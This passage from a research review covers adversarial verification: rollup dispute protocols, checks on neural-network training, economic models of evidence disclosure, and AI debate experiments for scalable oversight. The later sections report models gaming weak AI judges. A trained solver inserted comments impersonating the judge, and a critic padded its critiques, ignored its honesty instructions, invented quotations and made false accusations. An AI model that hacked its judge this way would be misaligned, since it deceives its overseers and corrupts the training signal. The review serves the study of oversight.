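*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) points out that the common claim by designers of these systems, that one honest participant is enough, depends on what that participant can spend. It defines "one honest player" as a quantity of resources, including computing power, transaction fees and deposits. If a protocol is safe only when the honest side can spend at least half as much as the attacker, a lone volunteer does not count as one honest player.

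Their protocol, also called Dave, assumes that an attacker can block messages for a week in total, in one stretch or many. Each side in a match has a chess clock with eight spare hours. To make the honest side run out of time, the attacker has to use up eight hours of its week, so it can do this about 21 times at most. Dave therefore eliminates a claim only after it has failed too often for blocked messages to be the explanation. In each round it puts claims with similar records into groups of up to four, so the honest side never fights more than three opponents at once. With *K* permitted failures and groups of *G*, a dispute among *p* claims ends in fewer than

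13*K* + log_*G* *p* + 2√(*K* log_*G* *p*)

rounds.

An attacker who creates a million false identities, each with a deposit of 3 ether (Ethereum's currency), loses 3 million ether. The honest side commits about 10 ether, 3 as a deposit and 7 for fees, and recovers all of it at the end. Nehab and colleagues estimate that the attack would cause a delay of five weeks, based on a computer search for the attacker's best strategy in disputes of up to 4,096 claims. The proved bound is much looser. With the same settings, it allows about 312 rounds of 18 hours each, or 33 weeks, and the fees would then reach about 47 ether. The attacker would still have put up some 60,000 times as much as the honest side.

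Nehab and colleagues also compare protocols under an attack of this size, including BoLD, which Arbitrum, one of the three leading rollups, adopted in February 2025. They designed BoLD's rivals in the comparison, though they drew partly on figures from Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs.

| Protocol | Honest side's deposit | Honest side's expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed tournament (single-stage version) | 1 ether | 1 ether | 22 weeks |
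| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| BoLD (three-stage version) | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |

BoLD is the fastest because the honest side fights every false claim at the same time. This requires it to raise more than 15% of what the attacker spends, but it gets the money back if it wins.

### Paying to keep a move off the record

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and the proposer of each block decides what goes in. Berger and colleagues, most of whom work at Offchain Labs, model an attacker who bribes proposers. The defender has to get *N* moves into *T* blocks, at most one per block. For each block she offers a payment. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out, and only the side that gets its way pays. If the defender's budget is *D* and the attacker's is *A*, the attacker can force a win if and only if

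*A* ≥ *D*(*T* − *N* + 1)/*N*.

To see why, suppose the defender offers *D*/*N* every time. The attacker can let at most *N* − 1 moves through and must block the other *T* − *N* + 1 at *D*/*N* each, for a total of (*T* − *N* + 1)*D*/*N*, the right-hand side. An attacker with that much money can stop the defender by matching every offer up to *D*/*N* and letting higher ones pass, because the defender can't afford *N* offers above *D*/*N*.

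A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party in a BoLD dispute needs up to 60 moves, so the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget. Berger and colleagues assume the attacker has $10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum, which means the defender needs about $12 million. They estimate that 2% of proposers run the default software, which fills blocks in order of the fees offered. An attacker can't bribe these proposers and would have to buy the whole block, at about 60 times the defender's price. Taking these proposers into account, the defender needs $5.6 million. If any of 20 people could put a move into each block, the defender would need about $600,000.

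The defender has an advantage because it needs to make only a few moves and has many chances to make them. If the challenge period lasted a day instead of a week, the ratio would fall from 832 to 119, and the defender would need about $84 million. The model leaves out an attacker who opens several disputes at once, which could force the defender to make more moves.

### Disputes over neural networks

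*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. When two providers return different trained models, the referee compares fingerprints they saved during training and narrows the dispute to one training step. It then finds the first operation in that step on which the providers differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

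Because of rounding, two honest providers may get different results. On a computer, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote versions of the common operations that fix the order. For a Llama language model with about a billion parameters, this added 58% to the time needed to produce outputs and 67% to training time on an A100, a powerful GPU. On the smaller T4, the increases were 218% and 374%. At least two providers also have to do the whole job. The total computation is still less than ten times that of an ordinary run, whereas cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much. So far the method works only on a single GPU and at 32-bit precision, which rules out training large models.

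Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, accept small differences instead of eliminating them. They measured how far the results of each operation vary across four types of GPU and set tolerances at three times the largest variation. This added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model. Their attempts to change models' outputs while staying within the tolerances all failed. Across four models, a dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model. But the challenger first has to rerun the job, and Yao and colleagues assume that it has computing power comparable to the producer's, though the referee can have less. In a dispute over the training of a frontier model, the challenger would therefore have to pay for a second training run.

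Yao and colleagues also calculate how large the penalty for cheating must be. Ignoring false alarms, it has to exceed the provider's saving from cheating divided by the chance of detection. A provider that saves $1 per job by running a smaller model and faces a 5% chance of detection must stand to lose more than $20. The challenger receives a share of the penalty, and that share has to exceed the cost of rerunning the job. This condition assumes that the provider cheated. A challenger who doesn't know which results are false also pays to rerun honest ones, so if one result in 100 is false, the reward has to cover 100 reruns. Volunteers may therefore lose money when cheating is rare. TAO also includes random audits, which users fund through their fees.

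In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a provider that fine-tunes a model for a client seals a record of the training steps before the auditor picks some of them to replay. This takes less computation than a second full run, but a single false step among thousands will usually go undetected, as with random checks on a long argument.

### Why most AI outputs don't fit

Refereed delegation requires both sides to start from the same input. A challenger without a model's weights can't rerun it, which is why Yao and colleagues limit TAO to open models and to verifiers the provider authorises. Honest runs must also give the same result, at least within a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026), another system that accepts results unless someone disputes them, fixes the GPU architecture, software versions and random seeds in advance so that others can repeat a run. An AI agent that searches the web may get different pages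 the next day, and nobody can repeat what it did unless the producer has saved the originals. The referee must also be able to carry out the disputed step. A referee can multiply two matrices, but an argument that a medical study is sound can seldom be reduced to a step like that.

Even when all these conditions hold, the procedure shows only that a particular model produced a particular output. That would help testers who suspect a provider of substituting a weaker model, but it doesn't establish whether the output is true or safe.

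Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) come closer to such questions in *Refereed Learning*. They note that the older protocols for refereed delegation, which Canetti helped develop, suit fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the referee can read in full. In their setting, two provers, one of them honest, help a referee decide which of two black-box models is more accurate. The referee draws test cases, and the provers report each model's answers and the correct ones. If the provers disagree, the referee checks one disputed value itself and then relies on whichever prover was right. For models that predict how proteins interact, this check might be a single laboratory experiment.

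The provers' share of the work can be large. If the referee can accept an error of one percentage point, the provers need on the order of 10,000 test cases. To identify the better of two models that are both almost always right, they may need an exponential amount of computation, even with full white-box access. The method also requires a correct answer that the referee can look up or measure, and there may be no experiment that provides one for a claim such as "this model is safe to release".

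## Economic models of argument between an informed and an uninformed party

Most judges can't rerun a disputed step, so they rely on the evidence the parties choose to show them. Economists model this as a game in which each party wants a particular decision whatever the truth is, and the judge wants the correct one. In the standard version, evidence is *verifiable*, which means a party can withhold a document but can't forge one.

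### What silence reveals

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost. If a buyer assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 50, every seller above 50 would show proof, and the silent ones would average 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would then show proof too, lowering the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on until only sellers with a quality of 0 stayed silent. *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design* (Dekel, 2016) credits this argument, known as *unravelling*, to Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In this model, a buyer who assumes the worst about silent sellers learns the quality of every product without needing a challenger.

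Unravelling stops early if some sellers have no proof. In a model by Dye that Dekel describes, each seller has proof with probability *p*, and the buyer can't tell a seller who has none from one who is hiding it. Let *v* be the buyer's estimate of a silent seller's quality. Sellers who could prove only a quality below *v* stay silent, so *v* must equal the average quality of two groups taken together: all the sellers without proof, and the sellers with proof of a quality below *v*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group has weight 1 − *p* and average ½, and the second has weight *pv* and average *v*/2. Solving for *v* gives

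*v* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a seller has proof | Estimate of a silent seller (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 96% | 17 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

A seller with bad results therefore gains if the buyer thinks it may never have measured quality. The buyer cannot easily rule this out. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) assumes that a party cannot prove it lacks information, so the buyer cannot tell an honest seller without results from one hiding bad results.

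The buyer also has to know roughly what *p* is and follow the reasoning to the end, and laboratory subjects often don't. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann obtained virtually full disclosure when disclosure was cheap and subjects decided one after another. Both changes reduced how many steps ahead subjects had to think.

### What an opponent adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a strategically sophisticated judge who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition to learn those facts. For other judges, competition is not sufficient in general, but it can be sufficient if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

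Suppose a naive buyer always rates a silent seller at 50. Sellers with quality below 50 stay silent and get a better rating than they deserve. If a rival wants the rating to be low and can also prove the product's quality, the rival shows its proof whenever quality is below 50, the seller shows its own whenever quality is above 50, and the buyer is always right. But if the rival has proof only one time in five, the buyer still overrates four out of five below-average products, by 25 points on average.

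*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) gives a similar argument for a choice between two actions. Whichever action is right for the judge, one of the two opposed parties also wants it. If that party can prove the facts at no cost, it will, so the judge can't choose wrongly. One informed party with a reason to disclose is therefore enough in any given case. But when the product is bad, that party is the challenger, and the producer's information, however good, doesn't help unless the judge treats the producer's silence as evidence against the product.

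Disclosure is seldom free, because lawyers have to sort and redact the documents and a company may reveal secrets. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, adding a second party can make the first less likely to disclose. Suppose a party's silence would leave the judge's estimate 10 points below what its evidence supports, and disclosure costs it the equivalent of 10 points, so it is just willing to disclose. If it expects the other party's evidence to move the estimate 4 points back towards the truth anyway, disclosure gains it only 6 points, so it stays silent. The judge can end up worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two are opponents.

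Penalties for concealment have the reverse effect. A party that hides bad evidence hopes the judge will think too well of its case, and a second informed party makes that mistake less likely to last. Kartik and colleagues find that a judge always benefits from an additional party when concealing evidence costs more than disclosing it. They cite, as an example, the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. These results assume that the parties hold separate pieces of evidence. If neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, a second party doesn't change what the first one discloses.

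### Placing the burden of proof

In an *adversarial* procedure, the parties present their cases to a neutral arbitrator, while in an *inquisitorial* one, the arbitrator investigates and decides based on the findings. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof in the way that extracts the most information.

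A simplified example shows how this works. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. The producer has proof of which it is nine times in ten and the challenger one time in ten, and each shows its proof only if it helps. The judge hears nothing in two situations:

- The claim is true and the producer has no proof. This happens in 5% of all cases.
- The claim is false and the challenger has no proof. This happens in 45% of all cases.

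Silence therefore means the claim is false nine times out of ten. A judge who rejects it by default is wrong in only 5% of cases, while one who accepts it by default, which puts the burden on the challenger, is wrong in 45%. An inquisitor whose chance of finding proof is the average of the two parties' chances finds it half the time, has to guess in the other half, and is wrong in 25% of cases.

If the two parties have proof with probabilities *p* and *q*, putting the burden of proof on the better-informed one gives an error rate of (1 − max(*p*, *q*))/2. In this example, the adversarial procedure has no advantage over the inquisitor when *p* and *q* are equal, and its advantage grows as they diverge. If the producer has a 90% chance of having proof and the challenger 10%, raising the challenger's chance to 50% would not change the error rate, while raising the producer's to 95% would halve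 it. Shin's working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), similarly reports increasing returns to improving an interested party's information, and none to improving the arbitrator's.

The burden of proof also affects what the parties try to find out. A producer who bears it wins only by showing proof, so it has a reason to test the claim. If the challenger bears it, the producer wins unless the challenger proves the claim false, so the producer gains nothing by testing it. Hay and Spier (1997) add that a well-placed burden can minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. Legal presumptions and disclosure duties can have similar effects.

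This result is hopeful for a challenger with few resources, because a judge who assigns the burden of proof correctly hardly needs the challenger to know anything. But the judge has to know which side is better informed. Kartik and colleagues think disclosure costs in litigation qualify Shin's argument. The assumption that nobody can falsify evidence matters even more, and Shin suspected that his ranking depended on it.

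Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, confirmed that suspicion. In his model, two equally informed parties can misreport the facts, but they lose more the further they stray from the truth. A party that gains 10 from winning and loses 2 for each point of exaggeration can exaggerate by up to 5 points before its losses exceed its gain, while one that loses only 1 per point can exaggerate by up to 10. The judge has to allow for such differences when weighing conflicting reports. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the judge can decide wrongly. Both always tell the truth only when the facts are so one-sided that a party would lose more from a lie big enough to win than it would gain from winning. Under the model's conditions, the inquisitorial procedure can be better.

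### Paying for the search

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) analyses a different problem, which arises when nobody has looked for the evidence yet. Suppose there may be evidence for changing a policy in one direction and separate evidence for changing it in the other. A search for either kind costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The policy stays as it is if neither search succeeds, or if both do, because the findings then cancel out. The employer can't observe effort, so it can only pay a bonus that depends on the decision.

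A single investigator who gets the bonus if the policy changes has a 40% chance of earning it after one search and a 48% chance after both. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to make that search worthwhile. The employer then expects to pay 6 for two searches that together cost 2. If searches succeeded 60% of the time, a second one would reduce the chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%, and no bonus of this kind would induce the investigator to do both searches.

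Two advocates, each paid only if the policy moves in their own direction, don't face this conflict. Each has a 24% chance of winning if they search and no chance if they don't, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each search, and the expected total cost falls to 2. This is an argument for using partisan challengers even when a neutral investigator is available. The argument depends on both advocates having equally low search costs and neither hiding what they find.

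Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, found that a naive, biased jury reaches the right decision even when the parties select their evidence, as long as both sides produce some. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains their model as a coin-flipping contest in which the jury estimates the probability *p* that a coin lands heads. The plaintiff pays for flips and shows the jury only the heads, the defendant does the same with tails, and the jury treats what it sees as a random sample.

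The model works because the party with the facts on its side finds favourable evidence more cheaply. To keep the algebra simple, leave out the jury's initial bias. Let each flip cost *c*, and let the jury award the plaintiff a share *h*/(*h* + *t*) of a sum *V*, where *h* and *t* are the numbers of heads and tails shown. A head costs the plaintiff *c*/*p* on average, and a tail costs the defendant *c*/(1 − *p*). Each side goes on until one more piece of evidence costs as much as it is worth:

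*Vt*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/*p* and *Vh*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *h*/*t* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury sees heads and tails in their true proportions.

Each side spends *Vp*(1 − *p*), which is $250,000 for a fair coin with $1 million at stake. Suppose the plaintiff can raise only $62,500. The defendant's best response is to spend $187,500, so the jury sees one head for every three tails and estimates *p* at 25% instead of 50%. The defendant also spends less than it would against an equal opponent. The result is similar if the plaintiff has enough money but pays four times as much per flip; the jury then estimates *p* at 20%. Selective evidence causes little error when the two sides are equal, but the error grows quickly when one side can't search as much as the other.

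The original result has other weak points. Both litigants know *p* before they start, and the jury cannot verify that unfavourable evidence exists. Botelho also reports that when Farmer and Pecorino (2000) changed the form of the jury's bias, competing evidence no longer removed it and could make it worse.

Whether a neutral investigator would do better than opposing parties depends on the same inequality between them. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality and find that neither procedure is better in general. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, conclude that the adversarial procedure delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable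 because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial system what a party can investigate depends mainly on its own wealth.

### The two procedures in the laboratory

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures in an experiment where one party knew a hidden fact. The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing the fact when the opponent had no clue to it, and the adversarial procedure was better when the opponent had a hint.

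A likely explanation is that an opponent with no information doesn't know what to ask, while even a little helps it direct its questions. In Shin's model, the judge overcomes this problem by counting silence against the informed party, but that works only if the judge knows which party is informed.

Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) point out that this experiment and the few others like it measured how much information came out and how accurate decisions were. The experiments took the disputes as given and left out trial costs, settlement and deterrence. An opponent with no information might never have brought the case.

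### Repeat players

The models above treat each dispute as a single event, but some parties go to court regularly. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished *one-shotters*, such as an accident victim or a spouse in a divorce, from *repeat players*, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor. In its ideal form, a repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one, and has the resources to pursue its long-term interests.

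A party that litigates repeatedly writes the form contract before any dispute arises and builds a record. It has ready access to specialists and knows the court staff. It can also risk losing some cases to do better over the whole series, which an accident victim with one claim can't do.

Galanter's most original point is that repeat players can "play for rules". An insurer might face 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, one of which is likely to set a precedent that would make it lose an extra tenth of the others. The precedent would cost it about $1 million, so it can offer that claimant several times the claim's value to settle. The claimant has no stake in future cases, so has no reason to refuse. The insurer then goes to judgment in the cases it expects to win, and precedents accumulate in its favour.

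Galanter supports the point about selection with figures from Scigliano's study of the US Supreme Court. The government appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. It won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two thirds, so selectivity may explain little of its success. The government's advantage was clearer when the other side appealed. It won 56% of those cases in 1964–66, while respondents as a whole won about a third.

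Galanter presented this as conjecture and noted some exceptions. A one-shotter who will never deal with the opponent again can fight without fear of reprisal, and someone who is often in court but has no money gets few of the advantages of a repeat player. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, separates two ideas that Galanter's article combines, that richer parties do better and that litigation experience explains why. Win rates alone can't easily separate the effects of money and experience, because large organisations usually have both.

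Later tests on court data gave mixed results. Wheeler, Cartwright, Kagan and colleagues (1987) studied 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970 and found that the stronger party had a net advantage of about five percentage points. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) found that the justices' ideology explained outcomes in the US Supreme Court better than the parties' resources did.

Both studies used decisions on appeal, but *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, describes Galanter's theory as an explanation of what happens in trial courts. Win rates also leave out people who settled or never sued. Galanter suggested that the most successful repeat players may be the ones whose opponents give up, which leaves no judgment to count.

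## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

Court records can't show how the same case would have ended if the weaker party had had more money. Experiments with AI debaters come closer because researchers can rerun a dispute with a different debater or judge, though so far they have mostly changed the judge.

A debate experiment can involve two inequalities. Both debaters may know more or be more capable than the judge, and one debater may know more or be more capable than the other. In an audit, the first inequality is present when the regulator understands less than both the company and its auditor, and the second when the auditor knows less and can do less than the company. Researchers have concentrated on the first because debate is meant to help weak judges.

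### Who debates whom

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) notes that earlier experiments created the gap between debaters and judge mainly by giving the debaters information the judge lacked or by using a less capable model as judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues hid a text from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues hid a text in some tasks and used weaker judges in others. Engels, Baek and colleagues did the same in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

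Three 2026 papers report experiments that hide nothing from the judge: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues), and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues).

| Experiment | Debaters in the main results | Judge | Judge's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
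| Khan and colleagues | Two copies of one model | People and AI models | Cannot read the text |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 | Four AI models, one of them Gemini Pro 1.5 itself | Usually less capable; in some tasks cannot read the text |
| Engels and colleagues | Apparently two copies of one model | AI models of varying ability | Often less capable; in some tasks cannot read the text |
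| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | One model as proposer and critic | A smaller or earlier model | Less capable |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | One model trained in both roles | A smaller model | Less capable |
| Carro and colleagues | Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | People and eight AI models | Less knowledgeable or less capable |

In all six, the main results come from debates between equals with the same information. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) even defines a judge's accuracy as its accuracy in debates between identical copies.

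Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

### Debates about a hidden text

Khan and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The judge saw only the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

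The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one a stand-in for the judge rated highest. This made AI judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, probably because a more persuasive liar in a debate also faces a more persuasive opponent.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped little or not at all. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better on its own. When there was a text, every judge did best by reading it directly. Much of the earlier success therefore probably came from debaters supplying evidence the judge couldn't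 see, and less from judges' ability to follow arguments beyond their own level.

Consultancy did worst when the consultant was wrong. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

Engels and colleagues varied the capability gap between debater and judge more systematically. They compared each model's success as judge or debater with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters fooled the judge no more often than weaker ones. Each set had only 20 questions. From the fitted trends, they calculated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a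 coin toss, if the overseen model were rated 400 points above the first judge. At that gap, users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The estimate assumes the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

### Human judges without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's beliefs when nobody hid any evidence. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. For example, US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market, but someone who thinks these airliners never existed will probably believe the policy was about exploratory research.

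Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The 507 human judgments were spread over five conditions.

| Condition | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after group discussion |
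|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Of the changes in the table, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. This result is encouraging but fragile, because the group started below chance, and 92 people guessing by coin toss would get a final score at least this far from 50% about one time in six. The consultancy group finished nine points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. However, it had started ten points higher and did not improve.

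Accuracy rose in all the other debate conditions, which makes the result more believable. Among people who judged the debate itself, with or without a later discussion, 75% of roughly the most confident quarter were right, compared with 61% overall. When the researchers combined small groups' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The AI judges made more than 75,000 judgments, and the effect of debate on their accuracy varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and consultancy lowered it by about as much. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the instructions gave the judges a true or false belief to start from, two of the five commercial models improved significantly and the other three barely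 changed.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models may be too weak to assess what they read. The human judges don't fit this explanation well, since they were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability and still benefited. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already.

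### When a critic is worth hearing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of models and found, as mentioned earlier, that a critic helps only if it outperforms the judge and the judge checks its claims. In each pairing, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows, among correct verdicts, how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

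| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

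In the two unsuccessful pairings, neither part of the condition held. In the three successful ones, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic, so the benefit there didn't come simply from more computing power.

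The condition compares the critic with the judge rather than with the proposer, which suggests that an outside challenger weaker than the producer could still be useful if it were better than the judge at spotting errors. Five pairings are too few to establish the condition as a rule, and the experiment can't confirm that a weaker challenger would be useful, because the critic was always the same model as the proposer.

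### Training and the exploitation of the judge

Researchers got these results by prompting models to debate. If a developer instead trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of *reward hacking*. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges of school-level mathematics were easy to exploit in this way.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. They based its reward on the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. With no critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and was doing so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its approval of the answers kept rising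 while their accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, paying the critic whenever the judge sided against the solver. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

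The two-point gain matters less than the lack of a later collapse in accuracy, because on tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no limit on critique length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The original instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to ignore these instructions because they conflicted with its reward.

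Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and restricting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and using bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver answer the critique improved accuracy considerably, bringing it close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone, even though the solver also began using capitals and accusations. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference. A reply therefore seems most valuable when the judge can't check an accusation for itself.

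A further experiment separated finding an error from proving it. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well with the correct answers as its training signal, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

Other training experiments have been less successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

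### When the honest debater is the weaker one

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) predicted that stronger debaters would sometimes win even when the question favoured their opponent, and suggested testing this by giving two copies of a debater different computing budgets. None of the experiments above deliberately makes the honest debater less capable or less informed than the liar and then reports how often the judge is right, and such a test is hard to find elsewhere in the literature.

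Debates between equals can't fill the gap, because differences in skill cancel out and only the advantage of being right remains. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Khan and colleagues rated debaters as chess players are rated, with separate scores for defending right and wrong answers. If *T* is the honest debater's rating when defending the truth and *F* is its opponent's when defending a falsehood, the honest side wins with probability

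1/(1 + 10^((*F* − *T*)/400)).

When copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other, the AI judge was right 75.6% of the time, which means that arguing for the correct answer gave an advantage of about 200 Elo points. If that advantage stayed the same whoever was debating, the judge would be right only half the time against a liar 200 points more persuasive than its opponent, and a liar 400 points more persuasive would win about three times out of four. For the human judges who were right 88% of the time, the advantage was about 350 points. The 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues report corresponds to only about 50 points, so a slightly more persuasive liar might have cancelled the advantage. These figures are extrapolations, and the advantage of being right varies. Khan and colleagues found that it was larger for more persuasive debaters.

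Khan and colleagues obtained their ratings from a tournament among 20 debaters, so some honest debaters must have faced stronger dishonest ones. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran a similar tournament with five debaters. Both papers mainly report how well each model defended right and wrong answers, which doesn't show how often a weak honest debater beat a strong dishonest one. The mistakes of Khan and colleagues' human judges offer indirect evidence. When these judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest side, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

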